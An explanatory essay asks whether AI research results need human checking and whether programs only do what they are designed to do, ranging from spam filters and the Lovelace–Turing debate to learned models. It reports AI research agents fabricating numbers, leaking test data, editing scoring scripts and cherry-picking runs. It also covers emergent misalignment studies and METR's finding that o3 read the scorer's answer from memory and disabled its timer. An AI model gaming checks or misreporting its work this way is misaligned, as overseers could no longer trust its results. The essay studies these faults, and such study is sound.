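# Can AI research results be trusted without human checking, and do programs only do what they are designed to do?

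## What are the two claims, and how does an AI system produce a research result?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out whole pieces of research. A person supplies a topic or question, and the system searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments and drafts a paper on the results. Arguments about how far to rely on such work often depend on two claims. The first is that nobody should accept an AI system's research result until a person has checked it. The second is that a program only does what people designed it to do.

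People join the two claims because the second seems to settle the first, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Some reason that if an AI system only carries out a design, it may be as safe to rely on as a pocket calculator. Engineers got the calculator's design right once, so requiring a person to check every answer wastes that person's time. Others conclude that the system cannot discover anything, because whatever it produces was already in the design. On this view, a surprising result is probably a mistake, and a person should check it. Critics of the second claim reply that modern AI systems behave in ways nobody specified. If the critics are right, the calculator comparison loses its basis, and the case for checking no longer depends on the idea that machines cannot discover things.

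Many people think of AI as a design that somebody wrote out. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed public data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. A third thought that AI systems can write because "programmers wrote down rules for how to write", and 39 percent chose the most accurate answer, that the systems learned from huge amounts of text. The survey did not cover either claim, so it suggests only that the second, that programs only do what they are designed to do, would sound natural to a large part of the public.

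### A rule written by hand and a rule learned from data

A program, in the narrow sense, is a set of instructions that a computer carries out exactly as written. A specification states what a system is supposed to do, and is separate from the code that runs. For a spam filter, the specification might be to throw away the mail the user does not want and keep everything else. A computer cannot run that specification directly, so someone has to turn it into something it can run, and there are two ways to do this.

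Graham (2002), a programmer, tried both in *A Plan for Spam*, and first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A typical rule discards any message that contains the word "click". That rule would have caught 79.7 percent of Graham's spam, with 1.2 percent false positives (innocent messages that the filter takes for spam). A person thought of the rule, and anyone who reads it can predict what it will do to a given message. The program can still fail to meet its specification, because the computer follows the rule exactly even when that means discarding mail the user wanted.

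Graham then wrote a procedure for counting words. It took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 innocent ones and gave each word a probability of marking spam. Leaving out some caps and cut-offs, the formula is

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

where $b$ and $g$ are the number of times the word occurs in the spam and in the good mail, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the number of messages in each pile. The 2 makes the filter lean towards keeping mail. A word that occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. For a new message the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, multiplies the probabilities together, does the same with their complements ($1-p$), and divides the first product by the sum of the two. Anything above 0.9 is spam. Two words at 0.97 and 0.99 are together enough for 99.97 percent.

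Nobody had listed "ff0000", the web code for bright red, as a suspicious word, but the counts showed it was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Graham's hand-written version also had a list of words, such as "Lisp" (a programming language), that let a message straight through, and the counting procedure produced the same words from the mail alone. Graham wrote the procedure, the doubling and the threshold, but the word probabilities that decide what happens to any particular message came from the data.

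Building Graham's table takes one pass of counting, but most current AI systems get their numbers through repeated small corrections. A spam filter might start with a weight of zero for every word, add up the weights of the words in a message, and convert the sum to a probability of spam, which at the start is always 0.5. Say the first training message is spam and contains "click" and "ff0000". The right answer is 1, so the filter is 0.5 too low, and with a step size of 0.1 the training procedure raises both weights by 0.05. The next message is innocent and contains "click" but not "ff0000". The filter's answer is now a little more than 0.5 too high, so the weight of "click" drops back to about zero while "ff0000" keeps its 0.05. After many thousands of such steps, the weights encode a rule for spotting spam. A learned model is a system whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on data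 in this way, called weights, rather than from rules that a person wrote.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, work on the same principle at a much larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes layers of connected nodes, with a weight for the strength of each connection. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers first run this process over billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, then train the model further, in part by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that the weights usually stay fixed once the system is in use, unless the developer keeps training it.

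The second claim depends on what "program" means. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often one created automatically by learning from data. Under that definition, the claim covers the model's weights as well as the hand-written code that multiplies and adds them. A narrower definition would include only the code, and two people who disagree about the claim may be using different definitions.

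### One study, from question to write-up

A research agent is a language model that plans, runs code or experiments and writes up results with little or no human direction. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software, called scaffolding, gives it a task, executes the commands it writes, such as searching for certain words or running a file, and adds the output to the model's next input. Each of these commands is a tool call, and the process repeats until the model ends the session. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 such runs on research tasks. The median run had 185 tool calls and the longest had 2,816.

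How much a person does varies. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an autonomous research agent if it chooses the next action itself in at least one stage of the research. In one project documented in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), people only set the initial search space, approved plans at a high level, supplied access tokens for a website, and gave the finished paper a sanity check and a light copy-edit.

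An invented study shows where things can go wrong. An email company gives an agent 10,000 correctly labelled messages: 6,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing between versions (the validation set) and 2,000 for the final test, half of them innocent. The agent has to find out whether a filter that uses pairs of neighbouring words throws away fewer innocent messages than one that uses single words, while catching as much spam. Most of the study's faults come from the catalogue of Siow and colleagues, who sorted violations of research integrity by agents into 14 types.

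The agent begins by turning the question into a plan. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to paper. Its model proposes an idea with an experimental plan, then scores its own proposal for novelty, feasibility and interest. At this stage, the plan may unobtrusively replace the company's question with a different one. The company asked about innocent messages, but the plan may measure overall accuracy, which can rise even as the filter discards more of those messages. The plan may also set up a comparison that the new method is bound to win, for example by allowing a day of tuning for the pair filter and none for its rival. Anyone who compares the plan with the company's request can see both faults, provided the agent saved the plan before the results came in and did not rewrite it afterwards.

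The literature search comes next. Graham had already suggested filtering on word pairs in his 2002 essay, though he had not yet tried it. An agent that never searches for the idea, or that finds the essay but reads only the search snippet, may claim the method is new. It may also cite a paper that does not exist, or cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it. The list of queries and opened pages shows what the agent looked for and read, and a reader can compare the reference list with the sources.

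The classic fault in the code is leakage. If the agent counts word pairs over all 10,000 messages, the filter draws on the test messages before the test, and its score no longer measures how well it would do on new mail. The same happens if copies of one newsletter end up in both the training and test sets. An agent could also edit the scoring script. All of this is visible in the code and its version history, but someone has to read them, and the leak may be a single line.

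Then the agent runs the code. A run may crash halfway, or take so long that the agent cuts the data down to 1,000 messages. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that each of the two systems they studied occasionally used only a sample of the data provided, or generated its own, without saying so in the paper it produced. Logs record which runs finished, on what data and with what settings. If the agent also saved the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), someone else can repeat the run and should get very nearly the same output.

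The agent now has to choose which result to report, and that choice can make a study misleading even if every number in it is correct. The single-word filter threw away 10 of the 1,000 innocent test messages. The agent tried twelve versions of the pair filter, which threw away between 6 and 15, and it reports the version with 6 as a 40 percent improvement. If pairs actually make no difference and every version throws away 10 on average, a given version still has about a 13 percent chance of throwing away 6 or fewer by luck. The chance that at least one of twelve does so is $1 - 0.87^{12}$, or about 81 percent. (This treats the versions as independent. Twelve variants of one method tested on the same mail are not, so the real figure is lower.) The usual precaution is to choose the version on the validation set and score only that one on the test set. Luo and colleagues call choosing by test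 results post-hoc selection bias and liken it to training on the test data.

A reader of the finished paper sees only the winning filter. The other eleven are only in the agent's files, if it kept them, and even a full log may not record why the agent preferred one run to another. For this reason, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that the minimum trace should include the candidates, their scores, the decisions to keep or drop them, any human steering, and a link from each claim to its evidence.

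The last stage is the write-up, where the agent can misreport sound work. Siow and colleagues distinguish cases by what the records show. If the paper gives an average over five runs but the agent did only one, they class the number as fabrication because the records contain no source for it. If the log has 6 and the paper has 4, the records contradict the paper. If the paper concludes from one company's mail that word pairs improve spam filtering in general, the claim is an overstatement, which the records neither support nor contradict. A paper can also attribute a real number to the wrong source, a problem that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines one numerical claim at a time. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) describes an agent that plotted its paper's only figure from a different result file than the caption stated, so the figure contradicted the table on the same page. To catch such errors,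 a checker needs provenance, the record of which run, data and code produced a reported number.

### What a check can establish

A check is any procedure that can reject a wrong result, whether a person or a machine does it. A human check is one done by a person. The first claim requires a human check but doesn't specify what it should establish. There are at least four possibilities: that the result is true, that it came from the work described, that it answers the question asked, and that someone understands why it holds.

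Whether a claim is true and where it came from are separate questions. If the paper on word pairs admits that its filter was the best of twelve on the test set, it reports the result's origin accurately, but the improvement may still be luck. An agent that made up the 40 percent without running anything could also happen to be right. Answering the two questions takes different work. The audit that Siow and colleagues designed checks, among other things, whether each number matches the records and whether the agent recorded it before writing the claim. The company can't learn from those checks whether word pairs will help with next month's mail. To find out, someone would have to test the filters on that mail, and they wouldn't need the agent's logs to do it.

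A true and honestly reported result can still fail to answer the question, as when the company asks about lost innocent mail and gets a paper on overall accuracy. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) grade whether a result answers the question separately from whether it is honestly reported. Scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers and specified in advance what a successful one must establish. Agents then submitted a paper with its code and logs, which was graded on integrity (no fabrication and no unverifiable claims), completeness (enough material to grade) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's requirements). Lee and colleagues offer these criteria as a tractable replacement for asking whether a paper is good science, and they do not list understanding as a separate condition.

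This point is the hardest of the four to pin down. Graham could look up "ff0000" in the table, see that it meant red text, and explain why it marked spam. The pair filter's advantage could be real, honestly reported and exactly what the company asked about, yet come entirely from one pair of words that the company's own newsletter server adds to every message it sends. The filter would have learned to let the newsletter through. Its advantage would disappear when somebody replaced the server, and nobody who checked only the other three points would see that coming. A similar audit question from Siow and colleagues is whether each causal explanation rests on an experiment that isolates the cause. Here, that experiment would be to remove the pair of words and run the comparison again.

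## Does a program only do what it is designed to do?

The idea that a computer only carries out its instructions is about a century older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the Cambridge mathematician Charles Babbage began planning the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed. Ada Lovelace translated an account of the engine in 1843 and added long notes. In the last one, Note G, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", two statements that people have argued over ever since.

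Lovelace wrote them as a warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. In the same paragraph she warned against undervaluing an invention once people find they had hoped for too much. She also did not think people would know the engine's results in advance. In Note F she looked at about 295 coefficients that astronomers had worked out for the Moon's motion. Their calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and on fourteen they disagreed even about whether the number was positive or negative. She expected the engine to eliminate calculation errors, and wrote that its users needed to know only the series of operations, even if nobody had ever worked the formula out.

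### The argument from Hartree to Marks

The word "only" came later, in a letter the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the *Times* in November 1946. He objected to the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain" and wrote that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) quotes the letter and describes Hartree as seemingly the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge Lovelace's work, in a 1949 book. In the same book, Hartree called it a "stimulating and exciting question" whether someone could build electronic equipment that learns. He did not claim that every possible machine could do only what it was instructed to do. Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, describes a dispute between Hartree, who valued computers for their speed, and the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected them to outperform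 people intellectually.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made two replies to Lovelace. The first addresses a variant of her objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," Turing wrote, admitting that this was largely because he calculated too little or too carelessly before running them. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise anyone wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Since nobody does, there is something to be gained from "the mere working out of consequences". As an example, he had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study its replies and predict the next.

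Turing's second reply was about learning. Writing a program for an adult mind would take too long, so he proposed writing a simpler "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He distinguished the rules that change during learning from the more fundamental rules that govern the machine. This was his answer to the apparent paradox that a machine with fixed rules could learn. A spam filter that learns, for example, changes its weights but keeps the same procedure for correcting them. Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and thought this made Lovelace's view look strange.

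Within ten years, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play such programs could show "a marked superiority" to the person who had programmed them. Wiener used them to argue against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that people might in principle understand anything they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is too late to be useful.

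Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints parts of the reply, in which he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still thought that people who shared Wiener's later fears were blaming the computer for human failings.

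More recent defenders of the claim have made its terms a little more precise. In *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, John D. Cook (2016) wrote, "Computers do what we tell them to do. Period." Cook's example is a program consisting of the single instruction `print(24*7)`. Somebody told the computer to multiply 24 by 7 and print the answer, so it was indirectly programmed to print 168. For Cook, AI only adds more layers of indirection. Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, argues that Lovelace meant both that computers can do only what we know how to order and that they can do all of it, and accuses Turing of exploiting the absence of "only" from her statement. The accusation has some merit, since Turing himself added the word when he paraphrased her later in his paper. The engineer Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, writes that "computers only do what they're programmed by humans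 to do" and concludes that AI will never be creative.

### Four claims in one sentence

These writers disagree less about what happens inside a computer than their tone suggests. The sentence "a program only does what it is designed to do" can stand for at least four claims:

1. The machine executes its code.
2. The designer can foresee the output.
3. The output matches what the designer wanted.
4. The designer put in whatever comes out.

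The claim that the machine executes its code is true, apart from hardware faults. Turing called such faults "errors of functioning" and distinguished them from "errors of conclusion", which are false statements produced by a machine that is working correctly. The claim also holds for learned models. The hardware multiplies and adds the weights as the code directs, and makes a random choice when the code calls for one. Cook dismisses the idea of a computer going beyond its programming as "only a way of speaking", and he is right about execution. But it is a mistake to take this as support for any of the other three claims.

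### Does the output match what the designer wanted?

An ordinary bug is enough to refute this one, and there is a bug in Note G itself. Lovelace set out, operation by operation, how the engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that turns up in many mathematical formulas. In her notation, the worked example is

$$B_7 = -\left(A_0 + 4B_1 + 14B_3 + \tfrac{28}{3}B_5\right), \qquad A_0 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{7}{9}$$

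The earlier numbers are $B_1 = 1/6$, $B_3 = -1/30$ and $B_5 = 1/42$, which makes $B_7$ equal to $-1/30$. But the fourth operation in the printed table lists its two columns in the wrong order. Even a perfectly built engine following the table would divide 9 by 7 instead of 7 by 9 on every run, and the formula would then give 139/630, or about 0.22. The printer may have made the error.

Here the instructions depart from the specification, but they can also meet a specification that is itself wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory achieves this, and the owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised people to make sure that the goal they give a machine is what they want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Defenders of the slogan generally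 accept that a specification can be wrong in this way. Halpern writes that robots will do exactly what we have told them to do, which is "not necessarily what we want them to do".

### Can the designer foresee the output?

A program as short as Cook's does only what it is designed to do. For longer programs, the answer depends on what counts as foreseeing what the program will do. Turing pointed out that anyone who has a computer's complete table of rules, its starting state and its inputs can in principle work out everything it will do. But working it out that way means doing the program's computation by hand, and a designer who had already done that would have little reason to run the program.

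A search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture shows the difference. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed a rule about sums of powers, one consequence of which is that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. Anyone can write a program to test this. It goes through the whole numbers in order, tries every way of writing each one's fifth power as a sum of four smaller fifth powers, and stops if it finds one. A programmer could understand every line and still have no idea whether the program would ever stop. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a search of this kind on a CDC 6600, one of the fastest computers of the time, and it found

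$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

One might hope for a general method that would settle such questions without running the program. There is none. The best-known form of this result is the halting problem, which grew out of work that Turing published in 1936, and which Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, gives as an example of a proof of non-computability that has met with general acceptance. The proof is short:

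1. Suppose there were a procedure $H$ that takes the text of any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input.
2. Use $H$ to build a new program $D$. Given the text of a program $P$, $D$ asks $H$ whether $P$ would stop if it received its own text as input. If $H$ answers yes, $D$ goes into an endless loop. If $H$ answers no, $D$ stops.
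3. Now give $D$ its own text. If $H$ answers that $D$ will stop, $D$ loops for ever. If $H$ answers that $D$ will not stop, $D$ stops. $H$ is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the limit to almost anything people might want to know about a program's results. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

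Meeting the specification of a spam filter is a property of this sort, and it shows how the proof goes. Suppose that a checking procedure could always tell whether a program meets the specification. Take a filter $F$ that does meet it, along with some other program $P$ and an input $x$. Write a new program that first runs $P$ on $x$, ignores the result, and then filters mail exactly as $F$ does. If $P$ stops on $x$, the new program is as good a filter as $F$. If $P$ never stops, the new program never gets round to the mail. So the procedure's verdict on the new program would reveal whether $P$ stops on $x$, and a procedure that could always do this would solve the halting problem. (The same argument works for other properties. If a program that never answers happens to have the property, one applies the argument to its opposite.)

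These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't make any particular program less predictable. Programmers can still prove facts about individual programs, such as that `print(24*7)` stops. They can also keep to kinds of program that always stop, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. Graham's word-counting filter is one of these. A language model also computes each next piece of text in a fixed number of steps, so if its designers cannot foresee what it will write, the halting problem is not the reason.

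The proofs also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a program that runs on it without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could settle the question by waiting, but Turing put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about $2^{165{,}000}$, so waiting is not practical. The theorems also give no reason to think that people can do what machines can't. Turing noted that his opponents had asserted, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits.

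The 1966 search alone therefore shows that the claim about foresight is false in general. The theorems show that even better tools could not make it true for all programs. How far designers can foresee the results of a particular system depends on that system.

### Did the designer put in whatever comes out?

Samuel's checkers program is the best test of this claim, because the two sides agreed on most of the facts. As Wiener described programs of this kind, they judge a position by a handful of factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. In the simplest version the score is

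$$\text{score} = w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + \dots + w_kf_k$$

where each $f$ is a factor and each $w$ is the weight it carries. The program chooses the move with the best score. Without learning, the weights stay as the programmer set them. With learning, the program stops from time to time, goes through its record of past games, and looks for the weights that would best have separated the games it won from those it lost or drew. Then it plays on with the new weights.

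The program's eventual wins against its author are limited evidence that it went beyond its design. Every pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than the engineer who designed it, and a checkers program also has the advantage of speed. The change in the weights is better evidence, because the programmer chose the factors and the method of adjustment, but the record of games determined how much each factor should count. Wiener also mentioned that the programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. This weakness did come from the design, because the programmers had made them follow one strategy throughout the game, and that strategy suits a crowded board.

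Samuel could be said to have put the final weights in, because they followed from rules he wrote. This seems to be what he meant by "subsidiary intentions". But if a person puts in everything that follows from what they wrote, then Euclid put in every theorem that anyone has since derived from his axioms. People do not normally talk about geometry that way, because they distinguish between stating the axioms and knowing the theorems. The two look alike only if one commits the fallacy Turing described, of supposing that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences. The sense in which Samuel's claim is true covers discoveries as well as routine calculations, so the claim cannot show that a program discovers nothing.

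Even in that sense the claim leaves out the data. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, was more careful and called a computer's conclusions "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". Graham wrote the program that picked out "ff0000" as a sign of spam, but spammers had filled their messages with red text. In Cook's other example, a software vendor claimed that a program had "discovered" the equation of motion of a pendulum. Cook objected that its programmers had told it to look for the best fit among a set of functions that included sines and cosines. That is a fair criticism of the vendor, but the measurements determined which combination would fit. Cook ends by granting that if anything here is mysterious, it is "the statistical regularity of the world".

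Marks argues instead that even if a search turns up something unexpected, the credit for creativity belongs to the programmer who chose the set of solutions to be explored. Lander and Parkin deserve the credit for their equation, but they didn't know it until the computer had finished. For someone deciding whether to believe a result, what people knew matters more than who gets the credit.

Marks judges whether a program is creative by the Lovelace test, which the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed. A program passes if it does something that neither its programmer nor another expert can explain. Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, which made a move no expert had expected when it played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He accepts that its programmers probably did not anticipate the move, but fails the program because they had trained it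 to play Go and it did only that. He thinks it would have passed if it had taken up a task they had not programmed, such as winning at Parcheesi. Marks is therefore judging whether the program stayed within its assigned task, whereas the Lovelace test depends on whether anyone can explain what it did. By his standard, a mathematician who spends a career on number theory and proves a great theorem in it has not been creative either.

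### Surprising people and originating something

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, has made the most careful case for Lovelace. She observes that Turing answered a question about surprise, although Lovelace had written about originating. In *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?*, Delacroix (2017) calls Turing's surprises trivial because they came entirely from his own faulty calculations. Other surprises, she argues, come partly from someone trying to originate something, and she finds no such attempt in current machines or in the Analytical Engine.

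Delacroix's later essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), applies the distinction to AlphaGo. She grants that AlphaGo's unexpected move was more than a trivial surprise, because it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. But a rainbow can also make people question their understanding of the world, without being an attempt at anything. She argues that originating something requires the ability to question and change the conventions one works within, while staying intelligible to the people who share them. AlphaGo picked one legal move out of a vast number, a kind of independence she compares to that of a pupil who has mastered long division.

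Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so Turing's first reply does not show that machines originate anything, and he did not expect it to silence his critics. But it does refute the claim that designers can foresee the output. Even a trivial surprise is enough for this, because a designer who is wrong about the output through haste has still failed to foresee it. His second reply, about learning, does not depend on surprise. Delacroix's answer to it rests on her judgement that learning systems "arguably" lack the ability to interpret shared human expectations. She wrote that in 2021, with AlphaGo as the main example, and the judgement would need new evidence before anyone applied it to language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

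Her argument has less bearing on whether to accept a result. Go players could study the move and learn from it without deciding whether AlphaGo had originated it. The correctness of a program's proof or measurement doesn't depend on whether the program was trying to challenge a convention.

### Why neither conclusion about trust follows

A machine can carry out its design faithfully and still give a wrong answer, as the Analytical Engine would have done by printing 139/630. Running it again would have exposed a passing mechanical fault, but not the slip in the instructions, since both runs would have agreed. The wrong Bernoulli number would still have been easy to catch without a person going over the arithmetic. Lovelace mentioned several formulas that yield the same numbers, and a second program using one of them would have given a different answer. Some people argue that an AI system is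 safe to rely on because, like a pocket calculator, it only carries out a design. But calculators are reliable because engineers had an exact specification, the rules of arithmetic, and made sure that the design met it. Someone would have to show the same for the AI system.

A machine that follows rules can still discover something. In the 1966 search, the computer followed its instructions throughout and produced an equation that contradicted a conjecture almost two hundred years old. The fact that computers follow instructions is therefore no reason to think that an unexpected result is probably a mistake. Experience with software can still be a good reason to look for a bug, because bugs are common and counterexamples to old conjectures are rare. In this case, anyone who suspected a bug could check the equation without seeing the program, by working out the five fifth powers and confirming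 that both sides equal 61,917,364,224.

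## What do learned models do that nobody specified?

Arthur Samuel chose the factors that his checkers program considered, and the program learned only how much each one should count. The designers of a language model leave even the factors to training. They choose the training data, the network (how many weights it has and how the code combines them) and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

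### One step of training

In the first stage of training, the loss of a language model on a piece of text is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (Strictly, models work with fragments of words.) A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. In its basic form, each step changes the weights by the rule

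$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights and $L$ is the average loss over a small batch of examples. The gradient, $\nabla L$, has one entry for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The designer picks a small step size, $\eta$. Because of the minus sign, each weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

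The spam filter that learned from one message at a time followed this rule. On its first message, the gradient entry for each of the two words was 0.5 − 1, or −0.5. Multiplying that by −0.1 (minus the step size) gives 0.05, so both weights rose by 0.05. The step would cut the loss on that message from 0.69 to 0.64.

The designer's intentions affect this calculation only through the loss and the examples. If two sets of weights have the same loss, nothing in the rule favors the one the designer would have preferred.

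### Two filters that agree on every training message

Training can leave a lot about a model undecided, even in a very small case. Suppose a spam filter checks whether a message has red text and whether it contains the word "winner". Each feature counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The filter multiplies each value by its weight, adds the two products and converts the sum to a probability of spam, with a cut-off at 0.5. In the training mail, every spam message has both features and every innocent message has neither. Each training step then raises both weights by the same amount, so any difference between them at the start remains at the end.

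Designers usually start a network from random weights. Say filter A happens to start with 0.5 for red text and 0 for "winner", filter B starts the other way round, and training adds 2 to every weight. The probabilities of spam come out as follows:

| Message | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Training spam (red text and "winner") | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Innocent training mail (neither) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
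| New message (red text, no "winner") | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Filter A throws away a charity's appeal written in red letters, and filter B keeps it. The two filters have the same code, data and training loss. The specification, to throw away mail the user doesn't want, determines a right answer for the charity's message, but the training data never contained that answer. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several rules that give different answers for new cases. This is how unspecified behaviour enters a learned model without a bug in the code or a hardware fault.

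One more labelled message would settle the charity's case. A language model, however, receives text about anything, and no set of examples covers all of it. The network and the training procedure make some rules more likely than others to fill the gaps, and learned models handle most new cases well enough for people to pay for them. But designers mostly find out which rules those are by training a model and examining it.

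The same thing happens with large models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how a model should behave, before the usual fine-tuning (further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples). Two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The fine-tuning examples did not fully determine the models' values, and in this experiment the designers deliberately used the earlier documents to shape them.

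### A method nobody wrote

Filling the gap can also produce something correct that no designer thought of. For their 2023 paper *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it got almost all the unseen pairs right too.

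The researchers worked out how. The network had converted each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers and $\omega$ is $2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. For every possible answer $c$ it then computed $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. It did this for a handful of values of $k$ and added up the results, so that the right answer stood out clearly.

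The researchers supplied no trigonometry, only pairs of numbers with their answers, a network and a loss. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with a somewhat different design learned another method for the same task. Even when the training answers determine what a network should compute, they don't determine how it does so. Finding out how took researchers a lot of work, even for a network that is tiny by current standards.

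### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw that it didn't mention. Afterwards the model gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

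How often it happened depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline rate of 20 percent came from eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The control experiments are more informative than either figure. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the flaws in the code can't explain the change by themselves. It seems to have mattered that the replies hid the flaws from someone who hadn't asked for them.

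In a 2025 follow-up, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that experts surveyed before the original work's publication had found the result highly unexpected.

Later experiments have cut the effect down to size. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment successfully, and deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. They then tried 12 open models, training each one on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They did this twice with different random seeds. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. After secure code, the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 finished a sentence about being betrayed by a friend with "end the friendship". After insecure code, the same model wrote about confronting the friend with a gun. But only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion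 weights, showed a significant effect with both seeds. (A second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first, so the exact sizes are rough.)

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 percent of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment results from too much training and can be avoided.

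*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which the effect came and went with seemingly minor properties of the training data, and argues that some of it may reflect quirks of the datasets and the way researchers measure it. These results suggest that a few bad examples don't reliably corrupt a model. They also suggest that a model's behaviour is hard to predict from a description of its training, since details that seem minor can change the outcome.

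### A high score without the work

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. Wiener's imaginary bottle factory, which met its production target and bankrupted its owner, is an example. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented real examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*.

One task asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run faster. The scoring program first worked out the correct answer, then ran and timed the model's code and compared the two answers. o3's code searched the running program's memory for the scorer's answer and returned it. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time the code accurately. METR counted this kind of behavior in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. The model could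 read the scoring code in the research tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

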